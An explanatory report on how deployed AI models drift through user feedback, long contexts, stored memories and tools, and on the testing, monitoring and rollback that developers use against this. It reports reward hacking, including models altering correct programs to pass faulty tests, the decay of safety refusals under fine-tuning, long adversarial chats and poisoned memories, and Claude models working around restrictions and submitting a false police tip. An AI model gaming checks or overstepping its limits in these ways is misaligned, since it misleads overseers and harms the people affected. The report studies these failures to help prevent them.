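Nobody knows why these models declined. A shortage of lessons is the obvious explanation, but Kongsilp doubts that it caused the decline on its own, because models in an earlier experiment kept their gains with even fewer lessons. That comparison is weak because the earlier experiment ended on day 14, when these four models were also still doing well.

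Repetition may have contributed. The store of recent lessons held the equivalent of 40 to 50 purchases. At 20 lessons a day, a purchase drops out after about two days, but at two a day it stays for three weeks or more, so the model trains on the same few dozen examples night after night. The study did not test this, but Kongsilp proposes training a model on true outcomes while limiting it to two lessons a day, which would show whether scarcity is the cause.

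### Customers who could not see the result

The simulated shoppers always knew whether a purchase was right. In another experiment, the model acted as a customer service agent for an airline and a shop. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who could not see the database where the agent made changes. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed.

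The judge correctly classed such customers as satisfied, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. A model with 1.7 billion parameters initially solved 25% of airline tasks and 11% of shop tasks, so picking conversations at random would have given roughly the same share of failures. In a check before any training, the judge detected approval after 30% of failed airline conversations but only 6% of successful ones. Customers may have been less pleased with correct handling because some airline requests should be refused.

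After 30 days the larger model solved 2% of the airline tasks. By contrast, training on true outcomes raised its airline score from 28% to 35%. About three quarters of the correct lessons came from the airline, where the model succeeded most often, and its score on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. With only three lives per condition and small exams, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

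All the users in the study were simulated, and both models were tiny by 2026 standards. A larger model may judge itself more accurately, and it may take more than one bad lesson to ruin it. But even a larger model can't learn something from a customer's thanks that the customer doesn't know.

### Goblins

The spread of the word "goblin" in OpenAI's models shows how training in one setting can change behaviour in others. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly after it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff investigating its verbal tics found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the release. The goblins mostly appeared in metaphors and alarmed nobody at first, but they became much more common with GPT-5.4.

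ChatGPT users could choose its personality, and the one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. It mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had designed to encourage Nerdy's playful style. When staff compared answers to the same problem, the reward tended to give higher scores to those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The habit therefore started with OpenAI's own reward rather than with users' ratings.

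OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Shared weights make this possible. Suppose a training step of size η in setting A moves the weights in direction g_A, and let g_B be the direction that would most increase the habit in setting B. The log-probability of the habit in B then changes by roughly

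η g_A · g_B.

This product is positive when the two directions are similar and close to zero when they are unrelated. A developer can decide to reward a habit only in A, but the directions' similarity depends on what the model has already learned.

PC Gamer reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in the default, but fell in Efficient and Professional. The habit seems to have spread most to styles similar to the one OpenAI had rewarded, although each personality's own instructions may explain some of the difference.

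OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some of the model's answers during reinforcement learning mentioned goblins. If developers reuse such answers for fine-tuning, the model becomes even more likely to mention goblins. The company later found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It has not published a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much from the reward.

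Users' ratings could start the same process. If people who chat for companionship reward warmth and flattery, training on their ratings may also make the model more flattering when somebody asks about a contract. Flattery is harder to find than the goblins were, because staff could search for the word "goblin" but no search term will find every form of flattery.

Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI added a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model outperformed a comparison model on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved its behaviour in other fields. When the researchers later used bad medical advice to fine-tune a model that had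 received this kind of training, its behaviour outside medicine worsened much less than that of a model without any reinforcement learning. They call this evidence preliminary because any reinforcement learning might have helped.

### Forgetting and the loss of safety training

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trace much of it to words that the new data never contain. Each training step makes the correct next word more likely and every other word slightly less likely, so a word that never appears only gets pushed down. The pushes are tiny, but Adam, a standard method for calculating updates, divides each one by its typical recent size. If a weight gets the same push g at every step, it moves each time by about

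η · g / (|g| + ε),

which is nearly the full step size η however small g is, unless the constant ε is large by comparison. Raising ε for the model's output layer removed 39–68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. In one of these settings, making this change and also mixing in old data removed 80%. A chatbot whose users write about only a few subjects would produce the kind of data that causes this problem.

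A model can also lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. Its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6% to 75%. The model could still recognize such requests, since ten examples of refusals brought the rate down to zero. Training only an adapter kept the rate at 2% after 100 examples, but the rate reached 45% after 5,000.

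These training settings were probably harsher than a commercial developer would use. Without an adapter, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, a drop that a developer would notice before release. Guessing would score 25%.

Most experiments of this kind cover one update, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cautions that such results do not by themselves establish drift over many updates. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn, and after each round they scored its safety based on refusals, truthfulness and bias. The score started at 91 and fell to 78, 62, 44, 33 and 25.

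Mixing safety examples into each round slowed the decline, but the score still ended at 51. No single round lowered it by more than 9 points, so a developer who compared each version only with the one before and tolerated a drop of 10 points would have approved all five updates, even though the score fell 40 points in total. The researchers' own method steers each update away from the weight changes that matter most for safety and retrains the model if its refusals drop too far. With this method the score ended at 82, but the model improved slightly less on the new subjects for most of the sequence.

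Models can also become less safe while training on tasks they set themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found lower safety scores after such training in every model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters. An agent that operated a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. In two smaller models, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. However, those two had started without the usual safety training, so their decline is weak evidence of how long the effects of safety training last.

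*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that large pretrained models for controlling robots forgot little when trained with reinforcement learning on one task after another. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions the model already sometimes takes, whereas copying examples can push it towards actions to which it gave a very low probability, which takes a larger change to the weights. Systems such as Cursor's Composer, which use reinforcement learning, may therefore forget less than those that copy accepted answers. These experiments show what repeated training can do to a model, but none of them used feedback from real users, so they do not show how fast any commercial chatbot is changing.

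### What a rollback leaves behind

A developer who finds a fault in version t can restore version t − 1. This brings back the old weights, but D(θ_t), the data that users produced while using the faulty version, is still in the logs. OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o, for example, did not remove the approval people had already given to flattering answers. If the next update trains on such data, the restored model can learn the same fault. In the simulated shop, a collapsed model would probably have collapsed again if it had been given its original adapter but kept its stored lessons, because nearly all of those lessons were failures.

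OpenAI's models also kept mentioning goblins after the fix. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that discourages the words but leaves the habit in the model's weights. The instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

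Bad data can also affect the reward model or automated test that judges a chatbot's answers. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* points out that if a developer updates this judge using answers that an earlier version of it selected, its blind spots may get worse with each round. Restoring an older version of the chatbot does not fix the judge, which will still select the chatbot's future training data.

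Cleaning the logs is difficult unless the fault has an obvious marker, and even a search for creature words found mentions of frogs that were mostly appropriate. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that filters designed to catch toxic text can miss harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's safety.

A more reliable method is to record which version produced each response, then exclude every response from the faulty version. This works when a fault appears suddenly, but if the fault builds up over dozens of versions released a few hours apart, there is no obvious version at which to start excluding responses.

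## How behaviour changes without retraining

Restoring an earlier checkpoint brings back a model's old weights, but the model may still behave differently from before. Its answers also depend on the text it reads before it responds, which engineers call the context. The context can include the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, stored notes, and web pages or posts that the model has just looked up. If θ again stands for the weights and c for the context, the model draws its answer y from

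π(y | θ, c).

A developer who freezes θ has fixed only one of the two. Users write much of c, and they can change it within seconds.

Models also pick up patterns from the context, which is called in-context learning. Someone who pastes in three invoices and asks for another will usually get one in the same format. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) explain in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that models rely more on such material as it accumulates, and that it can override patterns from training. The first version of ChatGPT could read only 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, at a time, so it lost the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Some models can now read more than a million tokens, enough for months of conversation to influence the next reply.

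### Bing's long sessions

Microsoft added a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In long conversations it made threats and told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries recall. Roose wrote that the exchange unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep, according to GeekWire.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone that Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft suggested that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. This copying is a case of in-context learning. The post also reported that 71% of users had given Bing's answers a thumbs-up, but that average is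 a poor measure of what happens in a few very long sessions.

Microsoft soon limited people to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. It also cleared the context after each session. In a second post under the same title, the company said that most people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. With the limit, nobody needed to recognize a harmful conversation to stop it. But the limit also cut off harmless conversations, and a five-turn limit would make today's coding assistants almost useless. Microsoft soon relaxed it. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reports an increase from six turns per session to ten, with a daily limit of 120.

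### Whether safeguards last

ChatGPT had a similar weakness two years later. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its safeguards.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured this decline in three open models, using one harmful request for specialized medical advice and another about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing, and another program classified every answer as safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and request, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies. In every case, at least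 two thirds of the decline had occurred by the sixth reply, so even a limit as short as Bing's might have prevented only part of it.

The simulated user's messages generally became milder later, yet the answers kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis suspect that a model's earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely. However, a user can still pursue a harmful goal with mildly worded messages. The study also covers only two requests, and no human checked the classifier's output.

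Users can also weaken a safeguard without trying to. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave excerpts to newer models and had each model write the next reply. Where users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the excerpt.

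Every extra 100 messages also raised the rate of replies linked to delusions by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for how often the original chatbot had already behaved that way. Extra messages had no clear effect on flattery. An AI judge scored the replies, and it had agreed with human ratings about 78% of the time. The earlier replies came mostly from GPT-4o, so the newer models were continuing conversations that they might never have let develop.

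The subject of a conversation matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far models' internal activity moved from the pattern of their usual assistant character during simulated conversations. The activity stayed close to that pattern in conversations about coding and writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, even though nobody was attacking the model. A developer who tests only long coding sessions could therefore miss this shift.

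A long conversation history makes some models riskier and others more cautious. Nicholls and colleagues tested five models using a conversation in which a researcher had played Lee, a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. The models received none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by a worrying message such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly when they had more of the history, which gave them more evidence that Lee was unwell. Grok 4.1 Fast was the riskiest model with no history, so a short test would have been enough to find its faults.

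The study used only one answer for most combinations of model, message and history, but the gap between the two groups was large. This gap suggests that a developer can train a model to treat a long conversation as evidence about the user instead of as a script to continue.

A model may also recognize a problem and still respond badly. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Four models never treated the messages as signs of illness. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated them that way from day 21, but never advised the user to take a break from chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on day 3, which the researchers considered premature. Because the messages were fixed in advance, the experiment can't show whether a better reply on day 3 would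 have changed what the user wrote on day 4.

OpenAI has reported progress in making ChatGPT safer in long conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites the company's October 2025 figure of more than 95% reliability in longer conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so outsiders can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails.

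### Reward hacking inside a single task

A model can also learn to game feedback while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, has to get more replies to a company's posts. Before writing each post, it reads its earlier ones and the number of replies to each. If the angriest post got the most replies, the next may be angrier. The agent gets better at attracting replies, and the growing hostility is a side effect that nobody measures.

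Pan and others drew attention to such side effects in 2024. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) defined the problem more narrowly. One model wrote an essay and revised it repeatedly, while a second model commented on each draft and scored it. People then rated the drafts by the same criteria. The paper counted a large gap between the second model's scores and the human ratings as reward hacking, even without side effects.

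*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that wrong feedback can lead a model to break a correct program. In one example, a model wrote a correct program, but two of the four tests used to give it feedback were wrong. When the software reported that the program had failed one of these two tests, the model changed the program to pass it. The new version failed most of the 16 correct tests that the model could not see. Both open and commercial models made such changes. Training on examples with wrong feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it. A user who confidently insists on a mistake may affect a coding assistant in a similar way.

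### How one memory reaches many tasks

A conversation normally stops affecting an AI system once it ends, unless the system stores something from it. An agent with memory may save each request, what it did in response and how the user reacted. In another common design, a model condenses many such records into general advice. When a new request arrives, software finds the stored entries that seem relevant and adds them to the context, so the agent reads them before it acts.

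One bad entry can therefore affect many people if they share an agent. If the agent handles N requests, the software retrieves the entry for a share r of them, and the entry changes the agent's action in a share q of those cases, it affects

N × r × q

requests. With 1,000 requests a day, r = 5% and q = 60%, that is 30 wrong actions a day until somebody finds the entry. The number can also grow. If a wrong action pleases the user, the agent saves it as another success, and software then has two bad entries to retrieve.

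Shao and colleagues tested both designs. They had a coding agent work through ordinary programming problems in three rounds and condense what it had done into strategies. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and successfully produced harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model whose weights never changed.

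For the other design, the researchers wrote 40 case histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in each of which a questionable action had received good feedback. They then gave seven leading models of 2025 a new request along with the history. On average, the models repeated the questionable action in 71.8% of cases, but they never took it without the history. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound.

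The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the experiment also indicates what could happen if an attacker planted false entries in an agent's memory. It doesn't show how easily an attacker could plant them. An ordinary user of a shared agent might be able to do so just by asking for something unreasonable and praising the result.

Something similar happened in a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, although the simulated customer was not an attacker. The researchers tested the agent with ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable up to conversation 50 and had collapsed by conversation 60. The logs show that between those two tests, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Ten requests are a small test, but the result suggests that developers may not see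 a gradual decline that leaves them time to react.

Shao and colleagues then told the agents to use memories only for reference and to decide independently. This raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% and cut the questionable actions from 71.8% to 51.4%, but neither rate returned to what it was without memory.

Memory can also protect people. Since May 2026, OpenAI has used "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult in a later conversation. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In tests across several conversations, the notes and related training improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some notes contain mistakes. A false note that someone is dangerous could make ChatGPT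 refuse that person's harmless requests.

### Agents that build their own tools

Some agents write small programs, save them and reuse them, which carries errors into later tasks much as a faulty stored memory does. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might first unpack an ordinary archive, then one built to write files outside the chosen folder. The second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of these cases the saved program was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound program without a necessary check.

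Agents can also collect tools from the internet. Researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The most careful model rejected 7.3% of the 371 samples. Even when told to assess each project's safety first, it rejected only 69.0%.

Even changing an agent's workflow can make it less safe. In another of the team's experiments, software searched for the procedure that scored best on programming problems. The winning procedure wrote three answers and combined or chose among them. With this harmless-looking procedure, the agent refused only 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%, partly because the last step favoured detailed answers, even when they were harmful.

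### Grok and the posts it read

Grok replies to people who tag it on X, and it reads other people's posts before it answers. In July 2025, its posts praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories.

xAI traced the trouble to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update restored old instructions about how Grok should interpret posts, according to the company's statement in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*. It was active for 16 hours. xAI switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, as *Groks instructies*, a copy of the company's posts, records. People could still use Grok in private chats, Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

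In an explanation that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI blames three instructions. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second was to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". Together they led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly. xAI says it identified the instructions through repeated experiments, including ablations, which remove one part at a time to see what changes. That is better evidence than Microsoft offered about Tay, although xAI did not publish the results.

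The account is incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a separate change over the July 4 weekend, when xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That instruction is not among the three, and outsiders can't tell how much it contributed. xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". The weights had not changed, but they still helped determine how Grok responded to the instructions, so another model might have become rude without praising Hitler.

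Echoing a thread explains only some of Grok's errors. CBS News reports that Grok repeatedly referred to a seemingly fictional woman named Cindy Steinberg and, according to users, appeared to draw on far-right troll accounts. Grok posted several corrections and then repeated the mistake, sometimes in the same conversation. A correction is just more text in the context, and the model may give it less weight than the surrounding posts.

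The affair then influenced a newer model, Grok 4. It had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the internet, found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and gave that as its answer. xAI responded by telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, according to a second post by Willison (2025). xAI had already removed the faulty instructions, but the record of what they had caused was still online, and Grok 4 could read it without being trained on it.

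Hostile users could get both Tay and Grok to post abuse from a public account. But many of Tay's worst tweets repeated users' words on command, whereas Grok read a thread and composed its own reply. The command that people exploited in Tay was there from the start, while xAI introduced Grok's fault at a known hour and could remove it. Whether or not Tay retained anything users taught it, Grok did not need to, because the posts stayed on X, where it could read them again.

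### Comparing the routes

| | Current conversation | Stored memory | Live public content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | The next reply | The next task that retrieves the entry | As soon as the model can find it |
| People affected | Usually one user, or readers of a public thread | One user, or everyone who shares the agent | Anyone whose question brings it up |
| Ease of inspection | The transcript is complete but often private | Entries are readable, but their effects are hard to predict | Difficult without a record of what the model read |
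| Ease of reversal | Start a new conversation | Delete the entry and any later ones based on it | Block the source or turn off search, since the developer can't delete the content |

Text is easier to inspect than weights. A developer who has saved the full context can remove one passage, run the same model again and see whether the answer changes. But reading a passage may not be enough to predict its effect. The coding agent's strategies came from ordinary programming work, and a reviewer would have had little reason to expect them to cut its refusals almost in half.

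A change made through one of these routes can also spread to another. Clearing the context, as Microsoft did with Bing, removes a change only if the system has not already saved a note about the conversation. A shared memory can carry one customer's demand into other customers' conversations. If an agent posts in public, its mistakes can come back to it in search results. If the developer later trains on the logs, a change that began in the context can also enter the weights.

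## What testing, limits on learning and regulation can guarantee

A developer who has saved every checkpoint and context can often find out why a system misbehaved. Users and regulators would rather know beforehand that it won't misbehave, and the usual evidence is that it passed a set of tests. This puts an upper limit on how often the system fails, but the limit is higher than one might expect and no longer holds once the system changes.

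### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a chatbot passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If p is its true failure rate, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^10,000.

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than that. On a service with 100 million conversations, a rate of 0.03% means 30,000 failures. After n clean tests the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a chatbot fails less than once in a million conversations would therefore take about three million clean tests. The tests can't show whether the true rate is far below the limit, or even zero.

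The limit also assumes that the test questions have the same mix as real ones. If 20 of the 10,000 tests concern a rare illness, the failure rate on that illness could still be as high as 14%. If an AI judge grades the answers and misses half of the failures, the overall limit doubles to 0.06%. Ten thousand rewordings of the same hundred questions are not independent, and may give the developer little more information than a hundred tests would. Hostile users look for questions that make the system fail, rather than asking random ones.

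Frequent updates weaken the guarantee further. A five-hour cycle like Cursor's can produce about 34 versions a week. Suppose each has a true failure rate of 0.03%. Each version then has a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, and the chance that at least one of the 34 does so is about 83%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to run about 22,000 tests on every version, or nearly 750,000 a week. Software can run that many tests if it can also check the answers, as it often can for code, but experts judging whether a chatbot handled a grieving person well cannot work that fast.

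### Surprises without learning

A model that learns nothing from its users can still surprise its developer when it works in an open environment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. One model also submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

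That model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form for tips, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Its instructions anticipated some dangers and prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

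Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, and the police site had marked the tip as spam. The company classifies most of the incidents as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. It has since turned off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring will catch such behaviour. This prevents further accidents, but testing a model offline reveals less about what it will do online.

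Freezing the weights would therefore not have prevented the false tip. It does make such a fault easier to study, because the developer can rerun the same model on the same page and check whether a new instruction prevents the fault. If a system learns from its users, the version that made the mistake may no longer be in use by the time anyone notices it.

### Slower updates

The simplest limit on learning is to delay it. If a system collects feedback for a month before training on it, attackers can't try a trick and see within minutes whether it worked, as they could with Tay. The developer also has time to look for attackers, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3. Training on a large batch reduces the influence of any one person or day. Cursor, however, uses large batches because live feedback is too noisy to show progress in small ones.

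Waiting doesn't help against patient attackers or honest users who all make the same mistake, and training on reactions to an older version of the model can exaggerate a habit. But delay can also improve the feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect coding assistants to take on longer tasks, so that programmers return only every few hours and judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Cursor would then get fewer but clearer reactions.

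### Checks and staged release

Tests before each release are good at catching lost abilities and common faults if the developer compares each candidate with a fixed older version as well as the latest one. Otherwise a long series of small declines can go undetected, as it would have in the experiment that fine-tuned a model on five subjects in turn. Tests also miss faults that nobody thought to test for, as happened with sycophancy in April 2025. Developers also have to repeat the tests for each version, so the amount of testing would grow with the number of versions if a company adapted its model to particular organizations or kinds of work, as Cursor is exploring.

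Staged release limits the damage from faults that show up quickly by giving a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a service with 100 million conversations a month gives a new version to 1% of its users for a day. Those users will have about 33,000 conversations. A fault in 5% of them would occur nearly 1,700 times and be hard to overlook, but a fault in 0.03% would occur only about ten times. If one affected person in a hundred complains, there is a 90% chance that nobody will report the rarer fault.

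Extending a staged release to more users or more days would help detect rare faults, but not faults that people like. OpenAI's small A/B test in April 2025 was a kind of staged release, and it made the sycophantic version look better. Harm that takes months to develop will also appear too late for any practical trial to detect. During the trial, the developer has to run two versions at once and keep their logs separate.

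### OpenAI's promise to block releases

Before the sycophancy episode, the tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was also developing tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. In May 2025 it promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking releases for these reasons based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests looked good.

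OpenAI also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Volunteers who want to give feedback may notice more than ordinary users, but they are unlikely to include many of the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot.

The clearest public case of OpenAI holding back a model because of its behaviour came in September 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorized behaviour. The delay shows that OpenAI will sometimes postpone a release because of how a model behaves. It does not show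 whether OpenAI would keep the hardest part of its promise, which was to block a version that users like because a few testers find it slightly off.

The goblin habit is closer to that case, although much less serious, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while the model still had it. The decision was probably reasonable, but it shows how much discretion the promise leaves. Outsiders rarely hear about the versions a company rejects, so they can't tell how often companies have put concerns about behaviour ahead of good user ratings.

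OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. In August 2026 it also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The immediate causes, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, were a break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents and signs that an upcoming model might have dangerous hacking abilities, neither of which had to do with learning from users.

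A month later, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any training run of this kind at the frontier. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case like those used in other safety-critical industries, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this "an aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. If a system also learns from the public, its safety case would have to cover the changes that this learning causes.

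### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring can find faults that tests missed, but somebody has to decide what to look for. Cursor was measuring how often its Composer model edited code, so it noticed that the model was avoiding edits. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the false police tip on September 28, more than ten weeks after Claude sent it, and told the police on October 7. A system updated every five hours could have gone through about 345 versions between the tip and its discovery.

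Even a deliberate search for incidents can miss some. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

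So monitoring on a very large scale is possible, at least when the developer knows what it is looking for. Software can easily detect an internet address, but flattery has no comparable marker, so a first scan for it would have to select far more conversations or miss many that contain it. These transcripts also came from the company's own tests and training, and searching users' conversations in the same way would raise privacy questions.

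Monitoring can also prevent harm if it works fast enough. Anthropic has built a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before the software carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. This works when an action is recognizably dangerous as the model attempts it, but a chatbot that slowly becomes more agreeable may never produce a single message that deserves to be blocked. False alarms also interrupt legitimate work.

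A rollback limits how long users are exposed to a known fault. But it can't undo what people did on the model's advice, and the fault can return through data the developer keeps, as happened with the goblins. A rollback also discards the newer version's improvements, which gives a company a reason to hesitate.

### A judge that training does not change

A developer can use a separate judge whose weights stay fixed, as Kongsilp did in the simulated shop, so that the judge does not deteriorate along with the model. Kongsilp's judge could also return no verdict, and the model then learned nothing from the reaction.

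A fixed judge still makes mistakes, and makes more on unfamiliar tasks. *Learning through Discernment* tested this by training the judge's second version nine more times, leaving out a different type of task each time. Kongsilp had set the judge to mistake no more than 3% of negative reactions for positive ones. On the types it had not seen, the rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.1%, and it was highest for booking and ordering, the type most like shopping. Limiting these mistakes also meant that the second version gave a verdict on only about 30% of the reactions in a test set. Training the judge took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

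Freezing the judge stops the model from changing how the judge interprets a given reaction. But the model can still change the reaction itself, for example by hiding a failure so that the customer is sincerely grateful. The judge also becomes outdated, because people may express disappointment differently in two years, and replacing it again raises the question of who judges the new one.

### Staying close to a trusted version

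Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that discourages the model from moving far from a version they trust. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π_ref is the trusted version and π_θ the model in training, training tries to maximize the average over prompts x of

R − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where R is the model's average reward on x and

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

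For each possible answer y, the developer divides the new model's probability of giving it by the trusted model's and takes the logarithm. The developer then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the new model's probability of giving that answer. The result is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how heavily divergence is penalized.

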